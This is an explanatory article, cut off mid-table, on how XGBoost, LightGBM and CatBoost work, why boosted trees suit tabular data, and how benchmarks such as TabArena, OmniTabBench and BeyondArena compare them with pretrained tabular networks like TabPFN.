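XGBoost by default splits every leaf at one depth before it moves to the next, while LightGBM always splits the leaf with the largest gain. Suppose a tree has two leaves after its first split, and their best splits have gains of 100 and 5. Splitting the better one would create a leaf that could then be split for a gain of 60. If the tree is limited to four leaves, its next two splits gain 105 when it grows level by level and 160 when it grows leaf by leaf. Growing leaf by leaf can produce deep, lopsided trees in which some leaves hold few rows. *Searches for the BSM scenarios at the LHC* (2024), a comparison of tree methods for particle physics, warns that this can cause overfitting.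 LightGBM therefore limits the number of leaves, to 31 by default.

Ke and colleagues proposed gradient-based one-side sampling to reduce the number of rows. A row with a small gradient is already well predicted and adds little to any gain. The method keeps all the rows with large gradients and a random sample of the rest, which it weights up to roughly preserve the mix of data that the tree learns from. With 10 million rows, it might keep the 20 percent with the largest gradients and a further 10 percent drawn from the others, or 3 million in total. Each row drawn from the others stands for eight, so the program multiplies its gradient and Hessian by 8, or (1 − 0.2)/0.1. Ke and colleagues proved that the error in the estimated gain shrinks as the number of rows grows, as long as the split is not too unbalanced. Mislabeled rows tend to keep large gradients and so end up in most samples, but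 the sampling is optional.

LightGBM reduces the number of features by bundling columns that are rarely nonzero in the same row. For example, one-hot encoding a district column with 50 districts gives 50 columns, only one of which is nonzero in any row. LightGBM can merge them into one column without losing information by giving each a separate range of bin numbers. If column A uses bins 1 to 10 and column B uses bins 1 to 20, LightGBM adds 10 to B's bin numbers, so a value from 11 to 30 comes from B and 0 means both are zero.

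Ke and colleagues proved that finding the smallest number of feature bundles is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. LightGBM instead uses a greedy rule, which adds a feature to an existing bundle if that creates few enough conflicts and otherwise starts a new bundle. A conflict is a row where two features in the same bundle are both nonzero.

Using all of these techniques, Ke and colleagues reported training up to slightly over 20 times faster than conventional boosting, at almost the same accuracy. The largest gains need sparse tables, because a dense table has few columns to bundle. XGBoost's 50-fold speedup also needs sparse tables.

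### CatBoost: categories without leakage

The Russian technology company Yandex developed CatBoost mainly for tables with many categories. Its trees are symmetric, so every node at a given level splits the data on the same yes/no question. A tree of depth 6 has only six questions, and the answers, read as six binary digits, give the number of the leaf. This makes predictions fast. The restriction also makes each tree less flexible, which helps limit overfitting.

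Categories are difficult when there are many of them, as with user IDs or ads. One-hot encoding would add a column for each, and LightGBM's approach of collecting gradient totals for each category at every step takes time and memory. A common alternative is a target statistic, which replaces each category with the average outcome of its training rows. To stop rare categories from getting extreme values, the formula mixes in a prior p with a weight a:

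statistic = (sum of outcomes in the category + a·p) / (rows in the category + a)

*CatBoost* (Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues, 2017) shows that this leaks the target into the features, because a row's own outcome is part of its statistic. If four customers each have a unique ID and their outcomes have nothing to do with the ID, then with a = 1 and p = 0.5, a positive row gets (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and a negative row gets 0.5/2 = 0.25.

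| Customer | Outcome | Usual statistic | Ordered statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| any new customer | unknown | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A single split at 0.5 on the usual statistic classifies every training row correctly. But new customers all get a value of 0.5 and land in the same leaf, so if half of them are positive, the model is right only half the time.

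Leaving out only the row's own outcome does not help. If the four customers share one category, each positive row gets (1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.375 and each negative row gets (2 + 0.5)/4 = 0.625, so a split at 0.5 again separates them perfectly. Calculating the statistics on separate rows does remove the leak. Chen and Guestrin did this for the ad log, replacing IDs with click rates from the first ten days and training on the next ten, but this left the first ten days out of the training set.

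CatBoost puts the rows in a random order and calculates each row's statistic only from the rows before it. In the table above, no customer has any earlier rows, so everyone gets the prior and the useless feature stays constant. Suppose instead that one category has four rows with the outcomes 0, 1, 1 and 1, in that order. Their statistics are 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.625, and a new case gets 0.7, calculated from all four rows. The early values are noisy because they are based on few rows, so CatBoost uses several random orders during training.

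Prokhorenkova and colleagues compared these methods inside CatBoost on eight datasets. The usual statistic gave a log-loss 1 to 57 percent higher than the ordered one. Leaving out the row's own outcome gave a log-loss 2 to 27 percent higher than the ordered statistic, and using separate rows gave one 1 to 8 percent higher.

Boosting has a weaker version of the same leak. A row's residual comes from trees that trained on that row, so it tends to be a little smaller than the residual of a new case. Prokhorenkova and colleagues calculated the effect for a target that is the sum of the effects of two yes-or-no features, fitted with two single-split trees. If the second feature adds 10 and there are 101 training rows, the model on average predicts 0.05 too little for rows with that feature and 0.05 too much for rows without it. With 11 rows, the bias is about 0.5. The bias almost disappears if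 each tree trains on new data.

To remove this bias, ordered boosting calculates each row's gradient from a model trained only on earlier rows. In principle this takes a separate model for every row. CatBoost keeps predictions only for models trained on the first 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rows, or about 17 models for 100,000 rows. It uses these predictions to choose the splits and then sets the final leaf values in the ordinary way.

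Ordered boosting matters less than ordered statistics. Replacing it with ordinary boosting, while keeping ordered statistics, raised log-loss by 3.9 percent on one dataset and 1.1 percent on another, both with fewer than 40,000 training rows. On the other seven datasets the difference was at most 0.6 percent, and ordinary boosting was slightly better on four of them. Ordered boosting also took about 1.7 times as long in a speed test, so it is mainly worth trying on small tables.

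| | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default tree shape | grows level by level, depth 6 | splits the leaf with the largest gain, up to 31 leaves | one question per level, depth 6 |
| Finding thresholds | bins; exact search optional | bins | bins |
| Categories | splits on groups of categories | splits on groups of categories | ordered target statistics |
| Distinctive method | presorted blocks and weighted sketch (2016) | row sampling and column bundling | ordered boosting |

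### The libraries in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on XGBoost concerns training on graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast but have limited memory. *Scalable GPU Accelerated Learning* (2018) describes how XGBoost could by then run all of training on a GPU, from finding quantiles to building trees. Version 3.0, released in February 2025, made it practical to train on tables that do not fit on the GPU. It keeps the data in the computer's main memory and sends them to the GPU in batches, whereas earlier versions kept a cache on disk and joined the data together during training. According to XGBoost's 3.0 release notes (2025), this can handle up to terabytes of data on hardware with a fast link between processor and GPU. Version 3.0 also added distributed training with external memory.

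XGBoost 3.1, released in September 2025, divides the data between main memory and GPU memory according to the hardware and the size of the table. Version 3.2, released in February 2026, sets the block size for building histograms on CPUs based on the cache size and the model's settings, instead of using a fixed value. According to XGBoost's 3.2 notes (2026), this makes some workloads up to twice as fast. Version 3.2 also added gradient-based sampling, an idea from LightGBM, to the histogram method on CPUs.

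The quantile sketch is still important. Version 3.3, released in June 2026, greatly reduces the sketch's GPU memory use, which often determines whether a job fits at all, according to the release announcement (XGBoost, 2026). Machines in a cluster now merge their summaries step by step in a tree pattern, and no longer each need a connection to every other machine.

Native support for categories took longer. XGBoost labeled it experimental until version 3.1, which also began saving the categories with the model so that each category keeps the same code in new data (XGBoost 3.1 release notes, 2025). The support has been on by default since version 3.3, so users who want their own encoding have to apply it before training.

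XGBoost's starting prediction used to be a constant, but the library now estimates it from the target column. Version 3.0 changed the estimate for a group of common losses, basing it on the mean of the targets. The same script can therefore produce a slightly different model after an upgrade, so anyone repeating an old comparison should record the version as well as the settings.

The manual for LightGBM's R package (Shi, Ke and colleagues, 2026) dates version 4.7.0 to July 2026. LightGBM's source code moved from Microsoft's account to an independent one in March 2026, with the same maintainers, according to its project page. CatBoost 1.2.10 dates from February 2026, according to the software index Scaladex (2026). CatBoost also has an option to grow trees leaf by leaf, and a recent release made it about 1.4 times as fast on CPUs.

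## Why do trees suit tabular data?

A neural network passes the values in a row through layers of simple units. Each unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed curve, the activation function, to the result. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss. With enough units or enough trees, both kinds of model can approximate almost any relation between features and target. So if trees predict better from the same rows, the patterns they learn most easily must be more common in tables than the ones networks learn most easily. A model's tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others is its inductive bias.

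*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) is the best-known attempt to find out which biases matter. The study used 45 datasets with columns of different kinds, limited the training sets to 10,000 rows, and tried about 400 random settings for each model on each dataset. The tree models were random forests, scikit-learn's gradient boosting and XGBoost. The neural networks were a plain network, a ResNet (a plain network with shortcuts between layers) and two transformers, which use attention to relate the features to each other.

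The trees beat the networks at every tuning budget. The datasets had no missing values, no categorical features with more than 20 values and no unbalanced classes, so the trees' lead did not depend on handling any of these well. To explain the lead, the researchers altered the data in ways that should help or hurt one kind of model more than the other. They did this only for datasets with yes-or-no targets and numerical features. The networks date from 2021 or earlier, so the results explain an advantage that newer networks have since reduced.

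### Only the order of the values matters

A split only tests whether a value is above or below a threshold. Splitting the rented flats at 70 m² puts the same three flats on one side even if the areas are converted to square feet or a logarithmic scale, or if a typing error turns the largest flat into one of 9,500 m². The gain is also the same, because it depends only on which rows fall on each side. A change of scale can still affect new cases that fall between two training values. The midpoint between 60 and 80 m² is 70 m², but on a logarithmic scale it is about 69.3 m², so a new flat of 69.5 m² would change sides.

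A weighted sum, unlike a tree split, is sensitive to the scale of its inputs. A value of 9,500 in one column can swamp all the others, and a column in euros counts for more than one in thousands of euros until training has corrected the weights. Users of neural networks therefore rescale the columns first, often with a quantile transform, which replaces each value with one based on its rank in the column.

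Grinsztajn and colleagues applied such a transform for all their networks, and the trees still performed better. Scale and outliers make networks more work to use, but they can't account for much of the gap in that benchmark. *TabFM* (2026), which introduces a pretrained network for tables, still attributes the effectiveness of trees to splits that cope with mixed column types, missing entries and irregular scales. This robustness applies only to the features. An extreme value in the target can still distort the trees, as in Friedman's simulations with heavy-tailed noise.

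### Irregular targets

A tree's output is constant within each box and can jump at any threshold. If a subsidy ends at an income of €20,000, one split can capture the change exactly. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, so they need more training or more suitable settings to reproduce a sharp jump.

To test whether this matters, Grinsztajn and colleagues smoothed the target in the training data, replacing each row's outcome with a weighted average of all the outcomes in which similar rows counted most. If a positive row lies between two negative ones that each have a weight of 0.6, compared with 1 for the row itself, its target falls from 1 to 1/2.2, or about 0.45. Smoothing over short distances clearly reduced the trees' accuracy on the unaltered test data but barely affected the networks. The trees had therefore been using real fine detail that the networks mostly missed.

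For this test, the researchers kept only the five most important features of each dataset, because smoothing works badly with many features. In their example from a dataset on electricity prices, with two features and default settings, a random forest classified 85 percent of the test cases correctly and a plain neural network 80 percent. The forest had picked up irregular patterns along the date column.

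Part of that difference may come from how the data were prepared. Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, list the electricity data among several datasets where simple preprocessing can change the comparison between models. For the electricity data, the preprocessing was to treat ordered columns as categories, which lets a network learn a separate effect for each value. They also report that several datasets in the 2022 benchmark contained columns that revealed the target. Removing these columns lowered every model's score and often changed how the models ranked.

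Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed the network instead of the data. Most networks use an activation function called ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Networks with ReLU tend to produce simple outputs. Teney and colleagues replaced it with a curve defined by about 50 adjustable points. They alternated between training a network with the current curve and adjusting the curve to improve predictions on rows not used in that training run.

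On 16 classification datasets from the 2022 benchmark, plain networks with ReLU activations generally did worse than boosted trees, but networks with learned activation functions caught up. This is good evidence that a bias towards smooth outputs held the plain networks back, although learning an activation function for each dataset is also a form of tuning. On some datasets, networks with simple outputs were the most accurate, so irregular targets are common in tabular data but not universal.

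### Columns that carry no information

Tables often contain columns that have little to do with the target. Each split in a tree uses the column with the highest gain, so trees usually skip these columns, and a column that is never used for a split has no effect on the model. A neural network's first layer gives every column some weight from the start, so training has to push the weights on irrelevant columns towards zero.

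Trees need enough rows to be protected from meaningless columns. Suppose the rent table had an extra column of random numbers. The best possible first split of the five flats puts flats 1 and 3 on one side, for a gain of about 444,000, compared with 300,000 for floor area. A random order puts those two flats together at one end 20 percent of the time, so the random column would beat floor area that often. With ten such columns, at least one would beat it 89 percent of the time. This becomes very unlikely in a larger table, because the gain of a real split grows in proportion to the number of rows while the best gain from random numbers hardly grows, but the risk remains in leaves with few rows.

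Grinsztajn and colleagues ranked each dataset's features by importance and found that boosted trees lost little accuracy even when the least important half was removed. Trees trained only on the removed features did poorly, so most of those features held little information and were not duplicates of better ones. Removing weak features narrowed the gap between the ResNet and the trees, and adding features of random noise widened it. The FT-Transformer coped better with useless features than the ResNet, so not all networks share this weakness.

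Some newer neural networks still lose accuracy when a table contains uninformative columns. Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, added noise columns to an artificial task with three informative features. TabICLv2 lost much more accuracy than TabPFN-2.6, another recent pretrained network. Making the noise columns near-copies of each other closed most of the gap between the two models.

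### Columns that mean something on their own

Suppose a table has columns for age and income, scaled to similar ranges, and someone replaces them with 0.8 × age + 0.6 × income and 0.8 × income − 0.6 × age. This rotation loses no information, but a rule about income alone now involves both columns. A tree that splits on one column at a time needs a staircase of many splits to approximate the slanted boundary. Marton argues that single-column splits suit tables because individual features often relate directly to the target, as loan status does in credit decisions.

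A plain neural network makes the same predictions if its data are rotated before training, apart from differences due to its random starting weights. Its first layer uses only weighted sums of the columns, and these stay the same if the weights rotate with the data. The starting weights usually favor no direction, and ordinary gradient descent then moves them in step with the rotated data. The network therefore has no built-in preference for the original columns and must learn from the data which ones matter.

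This costs accuracy when the data are noisy. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, studied a target that equals one of d columns plus random noise with variance σ², with m training rows per column. For any method that is unaffected by rotation, they proved that the average squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is at least

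(d − 1)/d × σ²/(σ² + m)

With 100 columns, 1,000 rows and noise as strong as the signal, m is 10 and the bound is 0.99 × 1/11 = 0.09, or 9 percent of the signal's variance. A method given the right column would only have to estimate its coefficient, and its error would be about 0.001. Without noise, the bound is zero.

The theorem covers a very simple target, but a method that does poorly on it is unlikely to do better on a complicated one. Warmuth and colleagues also showed that a small change to the network, replacing each first-layer weight with the product of two weights, avoids the problem. By contrast, Adam, a popular training method that adjusts the step size for each weight, tended to learn the noise before the signal.

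When Grinsztajn and colleagues randomly rotated their datasets, the networks overtook the trees. The ResNet, the only model that rotation did not affect, also overtook the FT-Transformer. Removing the weaker half of the features before rotating reduced the drop in accuracy, so part of the harm came from mixing useful columns with useless ones. The trees' advantage therefore depended on the original columns. The test does not show how much a network would gain from using those columns, because rotation lowered the trees' accuracy and left the ResNet's unchanged.

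### Which datasets favored trees in 2023?

*When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 algorithms on 176 classification datasets of 32 to about a million rows to see where trees win, trying up to 30 settings for each algorithm. On the 98 datasets where nearly all the algorithms finished, CatBoost had the best average rank for accuracy, 5.50. TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial tables, came second with 5.89, although it used a random sample of at most 3,000 training rows. XGBoost had 6.87 and the ResNet 7.65. Nearly every algorithm came first on at least one dataset and last on at least one other.

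The choice between trees and networks often mattered less than modest tuning. On about a third of the datasets, trying 30 random settings of CatBoost improved results by more than the gap between the best tree model and the best network at their default settings. Trees were the only family with a top result on most datasets, but their lead was often less than 0.01 percent of the range between the best and worst models.

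Trees did better on larger tables, on tables with many rows per feature, and on what McElfresh and colleagues called irregular datasets, which have skewed or heavy-tailed features. In the smoothing experiment, irregularity instead meant that the target changed abruptly as a feature changed. A table can be irregular in one sense but not the other. For example, incomes are skewed, but the risk of default could still fall smoothly as income rises.

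Several of these findings depended on how well the researchers had tuned the networks. Tschalzev and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 36 datasets that McElfresh and colleagues had picked as hardest. They tried 100 settings for XGBoost and for a plain network, chose among them by five-fold cross-validation (training on four fifths of the rows and scoring on the rest, five times over), and averaged the five resulting models. The plain network's average log-loss fell from 0.96 to 0.34, the same as XGBoost's. XGBoost still ranked slightly better on average, at 1.77 against 2.1.

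The strongest correlations between dataset properties and the trees' lead also nearly vanished:

| Property of the dataset | Correlation with the trees' lead, original tuning | With better tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rows (log) | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Rows per feature | 0.73 | −0.02 |
| Typical correlation between a feature and the target (log) | −0.90 | −0.16 |
| Share of the rarest class (log) | −0.85 | 0.18 |

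Skewness was not among these four properties, so this result does not settle whether trees cope better with skewed features.

### OmniTabBench: 3,030 datasets

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected far more data for *OmniTabBench*, starting with 8,558 datasets from three public sources. They used a language model to identify the targets and removed duplicates and datasets that were too easy or too hard, which left 3,030. They compared three boosted-tree libraries, four networks and TabPFN v2, a 2025 version of TabPFN for tables of up to about 10,000 rows and 500 features. Of the 1,815 datasets that TabPFN could handle, a tree model did best on 31.6 percent, a network on 33.9 percent and TabPFN on 34.5 percent.

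The datasets on which each family won also differed on average:

| Winner | Share of wins | Rows | Categorical columns | Skewness of features | Kurtosis of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 31.6% | 6,144 | 44% | 0.80 | 1.51 |
| Neural networks | 33.9% | 8,260 | 57% | 0.65 | 1.24 |
| TabPFN v2 | 34.5% | 2,773 | 37% | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that trees are the better choice when features are skewed (have lopsided distributions) and heavy-tailed. The difference in skewness between tree wins and network wins was statistically significant, but the difference in kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, was not (p = 0.76), so the evidence about heavy tails is weak.

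One study attributes trees' advantage on skewed columns to their using only the order of the values, but its own data preparation makes that doubtful. For every model, it clipped each numerical column at its 5th and 95th percentiles and then applied a quantile transform, which removed the outliers and the original skew from the networks' inputs. If trees still did better on columns that had been skewed, the reason may be something else about those datasets, such as a less regular target. Clipping also made all the values in the top 5 percent of a column identical, so the trees could not split them. Missing numbers were replaced with column averages, so XGBoost could not use its learned default directions for missing values.

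The settings probably favored the networks too. The tree models ran with default settings and 100 trees, without early stopping. LightGBM's default learning rate is 0.1, and Friedman's simulation needed 146 trees at a similar rate, so 100 can be too few. The networks could train for up to 1,000 passes over the data and stopped when their validation loss no longer improved. RealMLP, one of the networks, also had defaults that its developers had tuned on other datasets. Tuned trees might have won more often, though tuning would also have helped some of the networks.

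Comparing families by their best model favors families with more models. If all eight models had been equally good, the four networks would have won half the time, the three tree models 37.5 percent and TabPFN 12.5 percent. TabPFN's 34.5 percent is therefore much more impressive than the near-tie makes it look. It also had the best average rank, followed by the trees. Jiang and colleagues picked each family's best score on the test data, which a user could not do in practice. Because each dataset was split only once, at random, some of the wins must also be luck.

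The size of the collection is still useful. When Jiang and colleagues ranked the models on random subsets of fewer than 50 datasets, the order changed a great deal between subsets. This may be one reason smaller benchmarks have so often produced conflicting results.

### Causes and correlations

The experiments on smoothing, useless columns and rotation changed one thing at a time, so they support claims about causes, at least for the networks of that period. Comparisons between datasets can only show which properties are associated with trees winning, and their findings conflict. McElfresh and colleagues found that trees did better on larger tables, but in the 2022 benchmark the gap between trees and networks mostly seemed to shrink when training sets grew from 10,000 to 50,000 rows.

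Results for categorical features also conflict. In OmniTabBench, neural networks beat trees on tables with more categorical columns. But Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, a 2026 article on a benchmark of 189 classification tasks, recommends boosted trees for fairly small tables with many such columns. *MultiTab* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 196 datasets and found trees strongest where the categorical features had many different values. It also found trees strong when classes were balanced, whereas McElfresh and colleagues found them better when classes were unbalanced.

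Herre and colleagues tested hundreds of dataset properties on the 51 datasets of TabArena, a curated benchmark. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no property reliably linked to whether trees or neural networks did better. Using the properties to predict the winner on a new dataset was not really better than always guessing the family that won more often. They note that 51 datasets may be too few to reveal a stable pattern.

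Later networks that borrow some of the trees' strengths give further clues about the causes. *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning* (2022) proposes dividing each column into bins before the first layer and representing a value by how far it reaches into each bin. With bins of 30–50, 50–80 and 80–100 m², a flat of 65 m² becomes (1, 0.5, 0). The slope of the network's output can change at each bin edge, which makes irregular patterns easier to fit. The network also gets a separate set of inputs for each original column, which removes its insensitivity to rotation. Because the encoding makes both changes at once, its success can't show which mattered more.

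The learned activation curves of Teney and colleagues separate the two causes better. A curve shared by all the units leaves a plain network just as insensitive to rotation, yet it was enough to close the gap to the trees. Giving each input column its own curve worked even better, sometimes beating the trees, which suggests that treating columns individually helps too. *ExcelFormer* (2023) takes the same approach with a transformer designed to rely more on the original columns, and rotating the data harmed it more than it harmed the FT-Transformer.

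Averaging also explains part of the trees' advantage. A boosted model sums many trees, while most early comparisons used a single network. When Tschalzev and colleagues retuned the models using 100 settings and one validation set, the plain network reached a log-loss of 0.40 and XGBoost reached 0.36. Cross-validating and averaging five models lowered both to 0.34.

Pretrained models are the hardest to fit into these explanations. *TabPFN* (2022) reports that random rotation hurt LightGBM the most, left a plain network unaffected and made the original TabPFN only slightly worse. TabPFN therefore depended little on the original columns, yet it nearly matched CatBoost in the 2023 comparison. Evidently a model can do well on tables without the trees' preference for single columns if it has learned what tables are like from many examples. However, useless columns reduced TabPFN's accuracy, which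 its developers linked to its low sensitivity to rotation.

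## Are boosted trees still the most accurate models for tables?

Pretrained networks have overtaken boosted trees on tables of up to about 100,000 rows when the test rows are chosen at random. Trees were ahead in most comparisons up to 2022, when the original TabPFN came out. That model suited training sets of at most about 1,000 rows. TabPFN v2, published in *Nature* in January 2025, raised the limit to about 10,000 rows and later had the best average rank in OmniTabBench. *TabICL* (2025) reports that another pretrained network beat both TabPFN v2 and CatBoost on 53 datasets with more than 10,000 rows. In November 2025, *TabPFN-2.5* introduced a version for up to 50,000 rows, which clearly outperformed tuned trees on the benchmark TabArena. Researchers still disagree about which models are more accurate on very large tables, and on test data from later periods or from hospitals, customers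 or countries that are missing from the training data.

### How a pretrained network predicts from a table

A boosted-tree library trains a new model from scratch on the user's table, but the developers of a tabular foundation model do nearly all the training beforehand, usually on artificial tables. The user gives the network the whole training table and the new cases, and the network returns its predictions in a single pass without changing its weights. In the rented flats example, the input would be the five flats with their rents and a sixth with only its floor area and district. This is called in-context learning because the table serves as context, much as a prompt does for a language model.

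*Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024) reports that the original TabPFN was pretrained on about 10 million artificial tables. During pretraining, the network is given some rows of a table with the target filled in and predicts the target for other rows. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and over many tables the network gets better at predicting from tables it has never seen.

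*TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pretraining tables for a recent version of TabPFN are generated. (Léo Grinsztajn also led the 2022 study that made the best-known case for trees.) The generator randomly picks the number of rows and features and a diagram of causes and effects. It gives random values to the variables that have no causes and calculates the others from their causes, using randomly chosen formulas and some noise. Then it picks some variables as features and one as the target. No real table is used in pretraining, so the model cannot have memorized the answers to a benchmark.

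With log-loss, the best forecast is an average over all the artificial tables that could have produced the training rows, weighted by how likely each one is given those rows. Suppose the generator makes only two kinds of table, equally often, and a new case is positive with probability 0.9 in kind A and 0.3 in kind B. If the training rows are four times as likely under A as under B, the table is of kind A with probability 0.8, and the best forecast is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Statisticians call this the posterior predictive probability. The network learns to approximate it without listing the possible kinds of table.

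A boosted model learns only from the table it is given, while the network has already learned from generated tables what typical tables look like. That prior training should help most when the real table has few rows, and less when the table is unlike anything the generator makes.

The original TabPFN is a transformer that treats each row as one unit. The training rows exchange information, while each new row draws only on the training rows, so its prediction does not depend on the other new rows. The computation grows with the square of the number of training rows, from about a million pairs of rows in a table of 1,024 to a trillion in a table of a million. TabPFN-3 first compresses each row's features into a fixed-length list of numbers and then compares the rows, which lets it handle a million rows on one graphics processor. According to Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, this early compression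 can become a bottleneck when a table has very many rows and very many features.

### What an Elo rating measures

The main leaderboards for tabular models use Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each dataset is a round of games in which every model plays every other, and the model with the lower error wins. The software then finds the ratings that best fit the results. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

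1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64 percent of the time, 200 points to 76 percent and 400 points to 91 percent. Only differences between ratings matter, so each leaderboard fixes one model at 1,000. TabArena uses a default random forest and the newer benchmark BeyondArena uses default XGBoost, so their ratings are not comparable.

Elo ratings don't depend on the size of a win, so a model that is better by a tiny margin on every dataset gets a very high rating. TabArena therefore also reports a model's improvability, which is how much lower the best model's error is, as a percentage of the model's own error, averaged over datasets. If a model's typical error on rents is €100 and the best model's is €93, the first model's improvability on that dataset is 7 percent.

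### TabArena: random splits and up to 100,000 rows

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with an up-to-date leaderboard, meant to replace benchmarks that stay the same even after someone finds flaws in them. It uses 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates, each with between 500 and 100,000 training rows, and tests models on a random sample of rows from each dataset. At launch, boosted trees were still strong contenders, ordinary neural networks had caught up when given more computing time and ensembling, and foundation models did best on the smaller datasets.

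By 2026 the foundation models were ahead on the larger datasets as well. The ratings below come from the TabPFN-3 report, which took all the other models' results from TabArena's official records. "Tuned" means choosing among up to 201 settings by cross-validation, and an ensemble combines several of the resulting models.

| Model | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
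| XGBoost | 1215 | 1354 | 1379 |
| CatBoost | 1371 | 1410 | 1420 |
| LightGBM | 1189 | 1390 | 1438 |
| RealMLP (plain neural network) | 1234 | 1433 | 1514 |
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 1599 | | |
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 1677 | | |

Tuning and ensembling add 249 points to LightGBM's rating, enough for it to beat the default version about 81 percent of the time. CatBoost gains only 49 points, because its default settings are already good. CatBoost is 137 points ahead of RealMLP with default settings, but 94 points behind once both are tuned and ensembled. Whether trees or ordinary neural networks rank higher can therefore depend on whether a benchmark uses default settings or tunes every model thoroughly.

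Even with this tuning, boosted trees are less accurate than TabPFN-3. Its 239-point lead over the best of them implies that it wins about 80 percent of the time, which matches the win rate that Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues report. Its improvability is 6.9 percent, against 13.2 percent for CatBoost and 13.6 percent for LightGBM after tuning and ensembling. Together, the boosted-tree entries have the best score on the equivalent of one dataset out of 51.

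TabPFN-3's lead over the best boosted trees is similar across table sizes. It is 246 points on the 36 datasets with up to 10,000 training rows and 210 points on the 15 larger ones. With so few larger datasets, TabPFN-3's rating on them could be off by well over 100 points. The differences in error are often modest. On the 13 datasets with a numerical target, the best model's error is on average 7.3 percent lower than that of tuned and ensembled CatBoost, and 1.6 percent lower than TabPFN-3's.

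Two entries have higher Elo ratings than TabPFN-3. One, rated 1800, is a version of TabPFN-3 that does extra computation at prediction time and that its makers offer only as a paid service. The other, rated 1695, is AutoGluon, a system that trains many kinds of models for four hours and combines them. TabPFN-3 beat AutoGluon on 56 percent of the tasks, yet its rating is 18 points lower. This can happen because an Elo rating summarizes a model's results against all the others.

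A June 2026 copy of the official leaderboard for small datasets, in Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, shows nearly the same gap, with tuned LightGBM 253 points below TabPFN-3. But people from the lab that develops TabPFN also help run TabArena, as Mindful Modeler's *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* points out. The article reports no sign of anything improper and recommends also looking at TALENT, an independent collection of 300 datasets. On 274 of these, TabPFN-3 had the best average rank, both overall and separately for numerical, yes-or-no and multi-class targets. Its developers ran that test but took the rival models' results from other teams.

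Results from biomedicine alone are similar but more varied. *TabBioMed* (2026) compared 21 models on 94 biomedical datasets, and at least one foundation model was among the top five on 88 of them. That count favors a family with many entrants, because each one is another chance to reach the top five. TabICLv2 had the best average rank, 8.0 out of 21, so several other models often beat even the best single model on a given dataset.

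### The newest models

Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, has since replaced TabPFN-3 with TabPFN-3.5 as the default in its software package. A consultancy's October 2026 comparison includes TabPFN-3.5 and other recent rivals. In *Tabular Models Benchmark*, Kalelioğlu (2026) tested 13 models on 19 datasets of 435 to 48,800 rows, using five-fold cross-validation.

| Model | Elo rating |
|---|---|
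| LimiX-2 | 1503 |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1438 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1363 |
| TabFM | 1325 |
| TabICLv2 | 1022 |
| TabPFN-3 | 961 |
| LightGBM | 673 |
| CatBoost | 660 |
| Logistic regression | 554 |
| XGBoost | 527 |

Taken literally, the table implies that LimiX-2 would beat LightGBM on 99 datasets out of 100. The size of that gap is doubtful, because XGBoost came below logistic regression, a simple linear model. On the 142 datasets of BeyondArena, XGBoost with default settings had about half the normalized error of a linear model. The consultancy may have used poor settings for the trees or datasets with unusually simple patterns. The order of the foundation models also varies between tests, with TabICLv2 above TabPFN-3 here but below it on TabArena. Still, every foundation model in the table finished well ahead of every boosted-tree library, as on TabArena.

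### Random, temporal and grouped splits

All the rankings so far depend mainly on random splits, in which the test rows come from the same pool as the training rows. Whether that is fair depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* (2026), the paper that introduces BeyondArena, gives the example of a table of card payments. A random split is a proper test for someone who wants to find fraud among past payments for an investigation. If the goal is to stop fraudulent payments as they happen, a random split would overestimate the accuracy of a model that exploits information from later payments.

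The second person needs a temporal split, which trains on earlier rows and tests on later ones. A grouped split puts all the rows for one customer, hospital or country in either the training set or the test set, so it suits a model that has to work for hospitals absent from the training data. Random splits can make such tasks look far too easy. On Musk, a dataset for predicting drug activity, almost every model's error dropped to zero when the researchers replaced the grouped split with a random one. The ranking of the models also changed a lot. The rank correlation between the two splits, which would be 1 for identical rankings, was 0.49 on one of the two datasets they checked and 0.60 on the other.

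### BeyondArena: 142 datasets

The BeyondArena team examined 1,128 datasets by hand and kept 142, with training sets of 100 to a million rows. Of these datasets, 103 have random splits, 21 temporal and 18 grouped. The 11 models are a linear model, two kinds of random forest, the three boosted-tree libraries, two ordinary neural networks (RealMLP and TabM) and three foundation models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT). The benchmark took about 16 years of computing time and cost about $50,000. To limit the cost, the team tried only 25 random settings for each traditional model and did not tune the foundation models.

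The table shows which model had the best average rank in each part of the benchmark. For the traditional models, it uses the tuned and ensembled versions.

| Part of the benchmark | Datasets | Best average rank | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
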